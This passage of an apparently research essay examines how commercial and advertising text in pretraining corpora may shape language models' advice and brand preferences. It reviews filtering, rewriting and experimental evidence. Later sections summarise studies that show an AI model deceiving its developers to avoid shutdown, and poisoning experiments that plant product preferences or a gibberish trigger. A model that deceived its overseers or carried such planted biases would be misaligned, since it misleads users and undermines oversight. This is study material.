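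Deciding where to set the cut-off is harder. Removing only "heavy" and "pure marketing" documents keeps affiliate reviews that sound balanced. Keeping only documents rated "none" removes them, but also removes honest product tests, because the rubric places balanced reviews under "minimal". Idahl's team hasn't tested whether selecting by any of its ratings produces better models, which it calls the work's most important limitation.

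HPLT and Essential-Web come with published labels that users can use to find sales text and decide whether to remove it. Researchers can then compare models trained with and without such text, which they can't do if a developer deletes it without keeping a record. FineWeb's documented steps, as Henriksson and colleagues list them, include length limits, web address filters and removing duplicates, none of which specifically targets advertising.

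### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

Developers can also have a language model rewrite a page. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes giving a small model a web page and a prompt to rewrite it in a different format, such as questions and answers or a lesson-style passage. The developers then train a larger model on a mixture of rewritten and ordinary text.

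The REWIRE method uses rewriting to rescue medium-quality documents that a classifier would otherwise discard. BeyondWeb and the best-known rewritten part of Nemotron-CC instead start from pages that already scored well, and DatologyAI found that good sources give better results than poor ones. But Idahl's team found heavily commercial documents even in Nemotron-CC's "high" tier. A developer who makes five versions of each high-scoring page will also make five versions of any polished sales article among them, and a search for duplicates may miss the reworded copies.

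The benefits of rewriting look large. An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks when trained with BeyondWeb's text, compared with 56.6% for a lightly cleaned web corpus. DatologyAI, which developed BeyondWeb, sells data curation and so has an interest in this result. However, according to its report, the developers of several leading models also use rewriting.

Whether rewriting makes commercial text less misleading depends on what it changes, since a rewrite can remove the sales tone but keep the recommendation. For example, the original might say, "You deserve headphones that keep up with you. The Corvane 3 is worth the upgrade." A rewritten version might ask, "Should owners of last year's model upgrade to the Corvane 3?" and answer, "Yes, the upgrade is worthwhile."

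The rewritten answer could easily be worse than the original. A model can learn that sentences like "you deserve headphones" come from sellers and interpret the advice accordingly. It has less reason to discount the same advice when it looks like neutral information. A rewriter that preserves meaning well will tend to keep the recommendation, because it is the page's main point.

The benchmarks in *BeyondWeb* test abilities such as answering science questions and reading comprehension, so they can't show whether rewriting makes commercial text more misleading. A better test would be to rewrite a thousand known affiliate reviews and ask people whether each version still recommends buying and whether they can tell that somebody was paid. If most versions still recommend buying but few readers can spot the payment, rewriting has made the text more misleading.

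A developer could also tell the rewriter to attribute the advice, as in "A review site that earns a commission recommends the Corvane 3." This works only if the rewriter receives the affiliate link or a disclosure, but text extraction usually removes the link before the rewriting step.

### Training on one kind of text at a time

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, tested directly how different kinds of text affect a model. They used the register labels in HPLT to divide English web text by purpose, then trained a separate model on each kind. Every model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, with text repeated where a register had too little. To avoid favouring any register, they used a deduplicated but otherwise lightly cleaned version of the corpus. They scored the models on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

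| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5% |
| Unfiltered mixture | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2% |
| Opinion, including reviews | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions, including recipes | 44.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion, including advertisements | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
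| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained on informational persuasion, the class that contains advertisements and commercial sites, performed badly. It improved by 5.7 percentage points between the first measurement, at 2 billion tokens, and the end of training, about half as much as the model trained on the mixture. On one set of hard science questions, it did worse than random guessing.

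Adding opinion text to a mixture of instructions and descriptions raised the score from 46.6% to 47.5%, the best result in the study. The opinion class includes reviews, so many affiliate reviews may belong to it. A developer who followed these results would remove openly commercial pages but might well end up with more affiliate reviews, such as articles on the best headphones.

The experiment can't show how much advertising harms a mixed corpus. A model trained only on advertisements also lacks every other kind of text. The unfiltered mixture included informational persuasion, but Myntti's team didn't train a model on the same mixture without it, and none of the combinations of registers they tested included it. Informational persuasion also includes newspaper editorials, and the team didn't train a model only on text with intent to sell.

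The scores are also a poor guide to which text is good evidence of values. Lyrics and poems came last, although they probably express more of what people care about than how-to instructions do. Adding discussion forums lowered the best mixtures' scores. Choosing text by these benchmarks could therefore remove headphone owners' conversations along with the advertisements.

### Product knowledge and small traders

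Sales pages contain facts that may be hard to find elsewhere, such as which cartridge fits an old printer. Removing all advertising removes these facts too. Wu's team seem to have discarded 16 gigabytes of good text, which suggests that the loss isn't trivial.

The loss is smaller than it looks, partly because shops often repeat the same description, so a fact can survive on another page. In the manual review for Yuan 1.0, 12.6% of the advertising was duplicated, compared with 2.4% of the high-quality text. Prices and stock levels would be out of date by the time anyone used the model, and an assistant with a search tool can look them up. Removing promotional lines instead of whole pages could also keep the cartridge number while deleting the slogan.

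Benchmarks give only limited evidence about lost everyday knowledge. Jin's team compared models trained on WanJuan-CC and on RefinedWeb, which was filtered without an advertising classifier. The WanJuan-CC model did better on most tasks but slightly worse on a test of physical common sense, and it scored 58.1% on HellaSwag, compared with 60.7% for the RefinedWeb model. Wettig's team had found that models score higher on HellaSwag when their training mixture has more fashion and beauty pages, so the loss of commercial text may partly explain the lower score. But the two corpora differ in many other ways, including how aggressively their creators removed duplicates.

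Small traders' text is harder to replace than large companies' text. If a filter removes a large headphone maker's website, the corpus will still contain news reports and reviews about the company, but a village dressmaker may appear nowhere except on her own site. General filters already remove such pages unusually often. The rules that Lucy's team tested discarded 42% of pages from jewellery designers. An advertising filter could remove many of the pages that remain.

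These pages can also be good evidence of values. The dressmaker wants customers, but she may be proud of her work and mean what she writes about it. In a corpus without her site, most of the text about her trade comes from people who write about it for other reasons.

### Whether a model must read sales pitches to recognise them

An assistant that reads the web for a user needs to recognise sales pitches, and it might be worse at this if its developers had removed every example from its training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a similar effect for toxic text. They trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total.

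Models trained on a larger share of 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from activity inside the models. The classifiers were nearly one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained on the most 4chan text, and more parts of that model were especially good at the task.

Their explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions to store them in, so concepts overlap. A concept that is rare in training tends to overlap more. In a toy model, this overlap fell as the researchers added examples of the rare concept.

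Less overlap also made toxicity easier to suppress. Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text by default. But when the researchers pushed the models' internal activity away from toxicity during generation, adding 4chan text to the training data made the output less toxic, up to a point.

The analogy supports keeping some advertising, but probably much less than developers have now. Li's clean corpus contained very little toxic text, whereas advertising is common. If a tenth of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens were commercial text, a filter that removed 99% of that text would still leave 5.9 billion tokens, slightly more than the largest amount of 4chan text that Li's team added. But those tokens would make up only about 0.1% of the corpus, and the toy experiment suggests that the share matters as well as the amount. Even so, existing filters seem unlikely to leave a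 model unable to recognise an ordinary advertisement.

Disguised advertising is a more serious problem. A toxic post usually contains toxic words, but a paid review can use the same words as a sincere one. Filters most easily catch obvious advertisements and pages with disclosures, which help a model learn how sellers write. Filtering could therefore remove the clearest examples of sales talk while keeping the disguised ones.

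Developers can also label commercial text instead of removing it. Li and colleagues compare their approach with two earlier methods that add a toxicity label to the training text. A developer could similarly mark a page as containing affiliate links before text extraction removes the links. This would keep the product facts, the dressmaker's site and the examples of sales talk, while giving the model some information about the motive. The labels would have to be fairly complete, because a paid review that the detector missed would look more trustworthy than it does now.

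## Imitating sales text and adopting its preferences

Existing filters leave a lot of commercial text in a corpus, and they miss disguised advertising more often than open advertising. How much that matters depends on what a model learns from the text. A model trained on millions of product pages can write another one, but it may or may not favour the products when someone asks it for advice.

### Writing an advertisement and giving advice

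When a shop owner asks a model for a product page for the Corvane 3 headphones and it writes, "You deserve headphones that keep up with you," it is imitating sales text, as she wanted. Another user says their headphones from last year still work and asks whether to replace them. If the model recommends the Corvane 3 because sellers praised it in the training text, it has adopted the sellers' preference.

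The recommendation alone doesn't prove adoption, since the upgrade might be a good idea and unpaid owners might have praised it too. Adoption is a difference between two models that are alike except for their training text:

adoption = P(recommends buying, trained with commercial text) − P(recommends buying, trained without it)

Both probabilities refer to the same request for advice. Nobody can work out this difference from a single model's answers, however many questions they ask.

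A base model that only imitates sales text can give the same answers as one that has adopted its preferences, because a question about upgrading could continue as a forum thread or as the questions page of an affiliate site. In the earlier invented example, 40% of ordinary texts and 95% of commercial texts favoured replacing working headphones. If a base model treats both kinds of page as equally likely and imitates each accurately, 67.5% of its continuations will favour replacement. If post-training then makes it answer in the ordinary voice 95% of the time, the figure falls to about 43%. How often the model favours replacement therefore depends on how well it separates the two voices and which of them post-training selects.

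### The reassuring argument

There is a good argument that an assistant will be able to imitate sales text without adopting its preferences:

1. A base model learns how text continues in a given context.
2. The context reveals whether a text has a commercial purpose.
3. The model therefore stores the sales voice as one voice among many.
4. The corpus also contains complaints about advertising, from which the model learns how people judge it.
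5. Post-training builds the assistant from other voices.

If all five are true, the amount of commercial text in a corpus matters much less than its share suggests.

Older research gives the argument some support. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposed that a model groups writers who share features into "personas", which help it tell true statements from false ones, and reported supporting evidence from language models and an artificial setup. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents, and explains why prediction would encourage a model to learn personas. Inferring the persona helps the model predict the rest of a text, much as spotting a paid review does.

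### Reviews that hide their purpose

The second premise is the argument's weakest. A page with a price and a "buy now" button is easy to recognise, but fake reviewers and many affiliate reviewers want to seem independent. Mathur and colleagues found that disclosures are rare, and text extraction usually deletes the addresses behind affiliate links.

Training also gives a model only a small incentive to detect the disguise. Suppose that paid and unpaid reviews are equally common and differ only in their last line, which recommends buying in 95% of the paid reviews and 40% of the unpaid ones. A model that can't tell the reviews apart has about 0.91 bits of uncertainty about the last line, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A model that can tell them apart has an average of 0.63. The difference is 0.28 bits per review, while the uncertainty about all the other words in a long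 review might total thousands of bits. A model may still learn the distinction if this small improvement recurs across millions of reviews, but only if the earlier text contains some clue to whether the review was paid for.

A large model could combine many weak clues that people may overlook. For products with paid reviewers, for example, the reviews Amazon deleted were longer than those it kept. Such clues would help more with carelessly disguised sales text than with a magazine article whose author wrote honestly about nine features and exaggerated the tenth.

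### When one voice supplies the facts for another

The first premise correctly describes what training rewards, but a model uses the same weights in every context, so what it learns from one kind of text can change its answers in another. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes models that continued their pretraining on false statements. One model that had answered "puck" in several question formats switched to "ball" after the extra training, both when asked directly and in true-or-false questions. When all the added text was false, answers shifted visibly after roughly 100,000 tokens. Answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones.

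This is a harsh test because a model trained only on false statements has nothing to contrast them with. In an ordinary corpus, writers disagree about the Corvane 3.

For many products, however, hardly anyone writes about them without being paid. A model may have learned that sellers exaggerate and still have no information about a particular anvil except from paid text. When a user asks which anvil to buy, the assistant can answer in a careful, neutral voice using facts and rankings that all came from affiliate reviews. So even if the third premise is true, the user may not be protected.

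The complaints in the fourth premise are unlikely to fill this gap. People complain about advertising in general or about advertisements that annoy them, but they don't notice that a disguised review is an advertisement. To benefit from such complaints, a model would have to connect a general remark in one document ("these reviewers never even open the box") with an unlabelled review in another. It might instead learn to imitate critics when asked about advertising and reviewers when asked about headphones.

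### Where the assistant's character comes from

The fifth premise resembles an account called the Persona Selection Model. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training selects and refines one of these personas, the assistant. On this account, developers could select a persona with none of a salesman's traits.

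*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes post-training as assembling the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. The assistant inherits the fragments' values, including some that nobody intended. Many of the people who write friendly, well-organised advice about what to buy are affiliate reviewers, so developers who want an adviser with that style might also get some of those reviewers' values.

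*Story Imprinting* reports evidence that traits can spread in this way. When models were fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits and behaviour could transfer to the assistant, even though the stories contained no direct evidence about what the assistant is like. According to the paper's title, assistants absorb traits from characters they resemble. If this extends to the writers of web pages, a calm product expert who answers readers' questions should influence an assistant more than the writer of a loud advertisement does. This extension is speculative, because the stories came after pretraining and described characters' behaviour.

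*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that at least some of the relevant structure forms early in pretraining. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and pushing the activity along it makes the model express the trait more. Vectors taken from early in pretraining still worked on the model after post-training, though post-training reduced their effect, mostly during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This suggests that post-training can weaken a trait without removing it. These results don't show that models store a preference for buying things in this way.

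### Whether models separate sources

The reassuring argument requires models to treat text differently depending on its source. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with biographies of invented people. One eighth of the training tokens described a limited group, and each fact about them appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths were "junk" biographies drawn from 100 million people, most of whom appeared less than once. Adding the junk cut the amount the model could store about the limited group by a factor of 20, compared with training on that group's biographies alone.

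Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. The model learned that biographies with the token were worth storing, without being told what the token meant. When each fact appeared 300 times and the token was used, the loss disappeared.

Commercial text resembles both the useful biographies and the junk. Catalogue numbers that appear once are like the junk, and Allen-Zhu and Li give a random product's serial number as an example of something a model needn't learn. But a recommendation that hundreds of publishers repeat is more like a useful fact. When the junk described only 1,000 people over and over, it didn't reduce what the model learned about the useful group, so slogans repeated many times may take up little of the model's capacity, though the model may still learn them very well.

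Allen-Zhu and Li note that tagging the junk instead would also help, but they doubt it is practical because junk comes from so many sites. Affiliate pages could be an exception, since developers can find many of them by their links.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source labels on real web text. They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the names out for the last 10% so that the model could work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A model trained without domain names scored 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

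The labels also gave users some control over the finished model. It answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site came before them, and 53.6% when the address was 4chan's. Putting Wikipedia's address first made toxic output less likely. The model had evidently linked ways of writing to particular sources, as the third premise requires.

Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, which suggests that the benefit comes from knowing which pages belong together. That can help with commercial text, but a magazine's affiliate reviews share a domain name with its news reports, so the label would group the two. Gao and colleagues got similar scores with full page addresses, and an address ending in "best-headphones" might separate the reviews from the news. They didn't study post-training or test whether the model relied less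 on what untrustworthy sites claimed.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied trust directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave 4,000 famous people random aliases, then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about who each alias referred to, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that didn't.

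The researchers then trained the model on new statements about new aliases, with no questions to check them against. The model relied more on the statements with the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size. So a model can learn to rely more on a source that has been right before, without being told to.

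In a less comforting follow-up, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave a few false statements the good tag and a few true statements the bad one. When the tags were still mostly accurate, the model absorbed the false statements with the good tag more than the true statements with the bad one. A model might likewise absorb a paid review in a respected magazine more readily because the magazine's other articles are honest. On direct questions about who an alias was, the model also did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, which remains unexplained.

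A tagged statement in this experiment is also far easier to judge than a web page, because the model learned which tag to trust by comparing statements with answers that were always correct. A model can check claims about headphones only against other text about headphones. If ten affiliate reviews recommend upgrading for every owner who advises against it, each review helps predict the other nine, and the owner looks like the unreliable source.

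### Product preferences that researchers planted

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether pretraining text can make an assistant favour a product. "Poisoning" means adding text to training data to change a model's behaviour. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted text. For product preferences, they chose 50 pairs of competitors, such as Fitbit and Garmin, picked a winner from each pair at random, and planted conversations that always favoured the winner.

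They then put the models through two stages of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and DPO. To measure a preference, they asked a new question about a pair and compared the probability of an answer favouring the winner with the probability of a similar answer favouring its rival. After both stages, the models still consistently favoured the planted winners. Zhang and colleagues also found that 0.001% of the training text could be enough to make a model produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase, but they didn't test product preferences at that level.

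In a 2026 follow-up, Graf and colleagues tested several doses on three of the same pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). The table shows how often their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the planted winner. A model with no preference would choose it about 50% of the time.

| Planted share of tokens | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
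| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even at the lowest dose, 0.1%, the base model shifted by 19.0 points, but fine-tuning reduced the shift to 2.6. With 20 test comparisons for each of the three pairs, 2.6 points is between one and two comparisons, so it could easily be noise. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept much more of its shift, 7.4 of 18.6 points.

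This partly supports the reassuring argument, since larger models seem to keep less of a planted preference when they are fine-tuned into assistants. Graf and colleagues also made the planted text less conspicuous by removing the labels that marked it as a conversation. It still shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points, but none of that shift remained after fine-tuning, which further supports the argument.

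But Zhang's team found that preferences lasted through more post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern by size. The two teams used different numbers of pairs and different post-training data, and either difference could explain the disagreement. So far, small doses seem able to shift a base model's comparisons, and how much of that shift reaches the assistant seems to depend heavily on details nobody has worked out.

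Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the planted text, as developers increasingly do with web pages. About two thirds of the planted preferences remained, which supports the suspicion that rewriting an affiliate review can remove its sales tone but leave its recommendation.

Planted text is more concentrated than ordinary commercial text. In Graf's experiments, the planted text for each pair came from 40 short passages. At about 50 tokens each, they would have to appear some 26,000 times to make up 0.1% of the largest model's training text. Ordinary corpora rarely contain this much repetition, because developers remove duplicates. The planted text also favored only one side of each pair, whereas Garmin and Fitbit both market their products. These experiments therefore probably overstate how much ordinary advertising affects a model's choices between brands.

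The two experiments may understate how much sales text affects a model's preference between buying and not buying, since rival sellers all push toward buying. Product pages made up 11.5% of the tokens in Wettig's corpus before quality filtering, more than 100 times the highest dose in either experiment. Neither team asked its models whether a person with a working Fitbit should buy anything.

### Text selected for engagement

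Text that wins attention might affect a model in other ways than text that sells. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, divided Twitter posts into two sets of about 1.2 million tokens each. The "junk" posts were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts were over 100 tokens long and had none. They continued the pretraining of four existing assistants on one set or the other, then repeated a small amount of instruction training. These are the scores, out of 100, for an assistant with eight billion parameters:

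| Measure | No posts | Control posts | Popular short posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of complying with harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The last three rows come from a multiple-choice personality test built around everyday situations. The assistant was worse on every measure after training on the popular posts than after training on the control posts. More instruction training helped, but even when it used 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the assistant remained 17.3 points below its original level on the science questions.

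Some of this looks like imitation in the wrong context. After junk training, the assistant had answered without reasoning first in 84% of its failures on the science questions, as one might expect from a model that has just trained on very short posts. The reassuring argument assumes that a style stays in its own context, but here the short style carried over to questions that needed an explanation.

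Brevity explains only part of the effect. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the gap on the science questions was 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 when they selected by length alone. Length mattered more for harmful requests, where the gap was 28.6 points for selection by length and 6.4 for selection by popularity.

The personality scores are harder to interpret. The long, unpopular control posts alone raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, while an even mixture of popular and control posts produced a score of 29.4. Because the score varies so much, it gives little evidence of what popular posts in particular teach a model.

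The dose was also extreme, since the assistant was trained only on popular posts during this stage. When only a fifth of the posts were popular ones, it scored 71.2 on the science questions, less than a point below the control. In a second version, Xing's team had a language model pick out junk by its content, such as clickbait, exaggerated claims and attention-grabbing words. This kind of junk is closer to engagement bait, and its effects were mostly weaker. A mixture of 80% junk and 20% better posts, which is probably more clickbait than any pretraining corpus contains, did as well on the science questions as the better posts alone.

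Xing and colleagues limit their conclusions to Twitter posts and the models they studied. Most people who post there aren't paid to, and the tests didn't cover what the assistants would advise people to buy or value. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that the number of people who reacted to a text can affect a model trained on it, even when the model isn't given that number.

### Pretraining text about AI

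*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to the comparison needed here, because its researchers pretrained models with and without one kind of natural web text, pages about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. For the filtered model, the researchers removed those pages, which were 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and repeated other pages to replace them. They then gave the models situations in which an AI assistant could act as its developers intended or, for example, deceive them to avoid being shut down.

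Before post-training, the model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the filtered corpus chose it 31% of the time. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training text, raised the rate from 45% to 51%. Adding the same amount of text about well-behaved systems instead lowered it to 9%. On a second set of questions, which the invented documents were not written to match, the documents about bad behavior made no difference, and those about good behavior lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

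After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model with good examples. The model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan posts made toxicity easier to suppress later. Extra advertising might make a sales voice easier to train away, though nobody seems to have tested this.

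If commercial text works in a similar way, adding good text may help more than removing bad text. For example, developers could add owners' accounts, written a year after a purchase, of whether it was worth it.

However, a model can apply documents about AI to itself more directly than it can apply the headphones article, especially when researchers have told it that it is an AI assistant, as they did here. The characters in the story experiments were human, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

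### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have trained matched models with and without ordinary commercial text and then compared their values. Myntti and colleagues compared different kinds of text but measured only knowledge and reasoning. Models trained on filtered and unfiltered corpora exist, but the filters changed too many other things to isolate the effect of commercial text.

A proper version would start from the original pages, while the affiliate links are still there, and combine the links with ratings of format and commercial bias. Researchers could then train four models on corpora of equal size:

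- **Everything:** the corpus as it is.
- **No commercial text:** without any page that the links or ratings identify as commercial.
- **No open advertising:** without product pages and obvious advertisements, but with affiliate reviews and sponsored articles.
- **Labelled:** the full corpus, with a mark on each commercial page.

The replacement text should cover the same subjects. Otherwise the second model would be trained on less information about headphones, and its advice might change for that reason. There may not be enough unpaid text on some subjects, in which case researchers would have to repeat what exists or leave those subjects out of the test.

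All four models would then get the same post-training and take two kinds of test. In the first, they would write advertisements, which measures imitation. In the second, they would give advice in situations where buying is one option among several, such as a phone with a weak battery or a free weekend. Researchers should also ask the models questions that don't involve a product, such as whether strangers deserve trust, because commercial text might influence those answers too.

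If the reassuring argument is right, the first two models should give similar advice but differ in how well they write advertisements. If hidden purposes are the main problem, removing open advertising should barely change the advice, while also removing affiliate reviews should change it noticeably. The labelled model would show whether labelling the motive works as well as deleting the text.

A difference in advice would show that commercial text matters, but not which model is closer to what people value. To judge that, researchers would need to know which preferences people endorse. They could survey buyers a year after a purchase, tell them relevant facts such as the cost of a repair or the result of a blind test, and ask whether they would buy again.

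A well-funded laboratory could afford this experiment. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of Nvidia H100 processor time. Four corpora with three training runs each would take about 240,000 hours, roughly as many as rating all of Essential-Web for commercial bias. Each corpus needs repeated runs because two models trained on the same corpus can differ by chance. Researchers would also need about 1,600 separate questions to detect a difference of five percentage points around 50%.

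A pilot would take much less computing time. Graf's team trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters in about nine hours on four machines, or under 300 processor-hours if each machine held eight processors. But the effect that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found only became noticeable at about that size. A small model might adopt the sales text's preferences simply because it can't tell the sources apart, so a worrying result from the pilot might not hold for larger models.

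Agreement among the models would also be misleading if the detectors missed most of the disguised reviews. All four corpora would then contain them, and the models might all have absorbed the same preference. Researchers could estimate how many reviews the detectors missed by tracing a sample to their publishers and asking who paid for them.

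## Commercial preferences and promotional style in released models

Until someone trains matched models with and without commercial text, the closest evidence comes from released models. These models favour some brands and cloud services over others, and their prose often sounds upbeat and polished. Frequent praise in the pretraining corpus could explain both, but so could post-training that rewards upbeat answers, web pages the model retrieves while answering, or companies paying for placement.

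Two comparisons help to separate these causes. If a base model already favours a brand, post-training didn't create that preference. If the preference remains when web search is off, retrieved pages can't be the source. Neither comparison rules out the innocent explanation that people widely recommend a brand because it is good.

### Famous brands and recommended brands

Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, gave GPT-4o and three smaller models 8,728 sentences to complete. A sentence might mention shoes from "Nike (a global brand)" or "Jmofs (a local brand in Nigeria)", and the model chose between words such as "fashionable", "unfashionable" and "alright". All four models tended to associate global brands with praise. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.14 when the sentences named brands and 0.39 when they said only "global brand" or "local brand". Much of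 the effect seems to come from the words "global" and "local" rather than from praise for particular companies.

The preference also depended on the prompt. When the prompt gave the buyer's country and said both options cost the same, GPT-4o suggested the local brand 75% of the time. When the buyer wanted gifts for two friends, it suggested a luxury brand for 99% of friends in rich countries and 2% of friends in poor ones, although the buyer was paying for both gifts.

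Newer models often recommend a brand other than the most famous one. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) questioned 102 models about 42 product categories. The models most often said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but most often chose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common answer changed in this way in 26 of the 42 categories, for example from Chrome to Firefox, WhatsApp to Signal and Walmart to Aldi.

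If models simply repeated the most advertised brand, they would presumably have recommended Nike. Affiliate commissions don't explain the recommendation of Signal well either, since it is a free app from a non-profit. The recommendation of Brooks is more ambiguous. Many runners like its shoes, but a paid reviewer also has reason to recommend a specialist brand, because readers already know about Nike.

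In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with web search switched off. They asked each model 40 times for up to five brands in each of five categories, such as hiking jackets and cordless drills. Some well-known brands, including L.L.Bean and Craftsman, never appeared.

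The researchers then compared the prominence of 82 brands in the answers with five measures of public visibility. Google search interest was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.63. Advertising spending added almost no predictive power when they considered the measures together. This is some evidence that companies can't get recommendations just by advertising more. But a television campaign adds little text to the web, and Common Crawl misses most banner advertisements, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of affiliate reviews. Search interest could be a rough measure of commercial text, because publishers write reviews of whatever people search for. It could also reflect product quality, and Malthouse and colleagues make no causal claim.

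The two missing brands, Craftsman and L.L.Bean, appeared in 35.4% and 5.4% of the lists, respectively, when the prompts described a realistic buyer's needs. When the prompts borrowed language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models had apparently learned how these companies sell themselves without recommending them by default, which fits the idea that a model can imitate sales text without adopting its preferences.

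These studies measure only how models choose between rival sellers, not whether they encourage people to buy things they don't need. Malthouse and colleagues, for example, began their prompts with "I am looking for a hiking jacket" and told the model to return only brand names, so it couldn't suggest repairing an old jacket.

### When the preference appears in training

Parikh also compared base models with their assistant versions, using three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy chose from a short list that included both the famous brand and the one that the 102 models usually picked. The table shows the probability of choosing the usual pick over the famous brand, averaged over the 26 categories where the two differ. A model with no preference would score 50%.

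| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | about 76% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | 69% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | about 73% |

The base models had a mild preference, but most of the final preference appeared during DPO. The DPO answer pairs contained almost no relevant recommendations. Among 260,000 pairs for OLMo 3, Parikh found the model's usual pick in three preferred answers and one rejected answer.

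DPO also changed choices that didn't involve brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO, with most of the increase coming from ketchup. This looks more like a general shift toward less obvious answers than something the model learned about products.

Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the other language models that helped judge which answers were better. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu, and DPO moved Tulu's choices eight percentage points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. This evidence is only suggestive, because Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers.

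These results point to post-training as a major cause, but they don't rule out the pretraining corpus. Tulu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. It had already learned from its corpus to associate Firefox with recommendations and Chrome with being well known. DPO may have strengthened these associations. The models that judged the answers may also have learned their preferences partly from affiliate reviews in their own training data.

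The evidence on timing has limits. All three models come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. For OLMo 3 7B, the probabilities changed during DPO, but the answers it generated didn't change until the reinforcement learning that followed.

Post-training may also explain why some models favour their developer's assistant. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their recommendations of an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But the pattern doesn't extend to all of a developer's products, since Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

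### Pages and payments at answer time

Many assistants can search the web, and what they find can change their recommendations considerably. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) tracked how often GPT and Gemini mentioned particular brands when asked the same questions repeatedly. The table gives the rates for GPT.

| Brand's earlier record | Its own site did not turn up | Its own site turned up |
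|---|---|---|
| GPT had rarely mentioned it | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| GPT had often mentioned it | 32.0% | 82.0% |

Gemini's figures were similar. Both the brand's record and the retrieved page seem to matter, but the record doesn't isolate what the model learned in training, because earlier answers may have relied on the same pages.

Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, compared Perplexity's search-based system with two models that did not use search, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 and Gemini agreed on the most-mentioned brand more often than either agreed with Perplexity. This is consistent with retrieved pages changing the answer, but Perplexity's system may also differ in other ways. Żatuchin is affiliated with a university and a company, Rankfor.AI.

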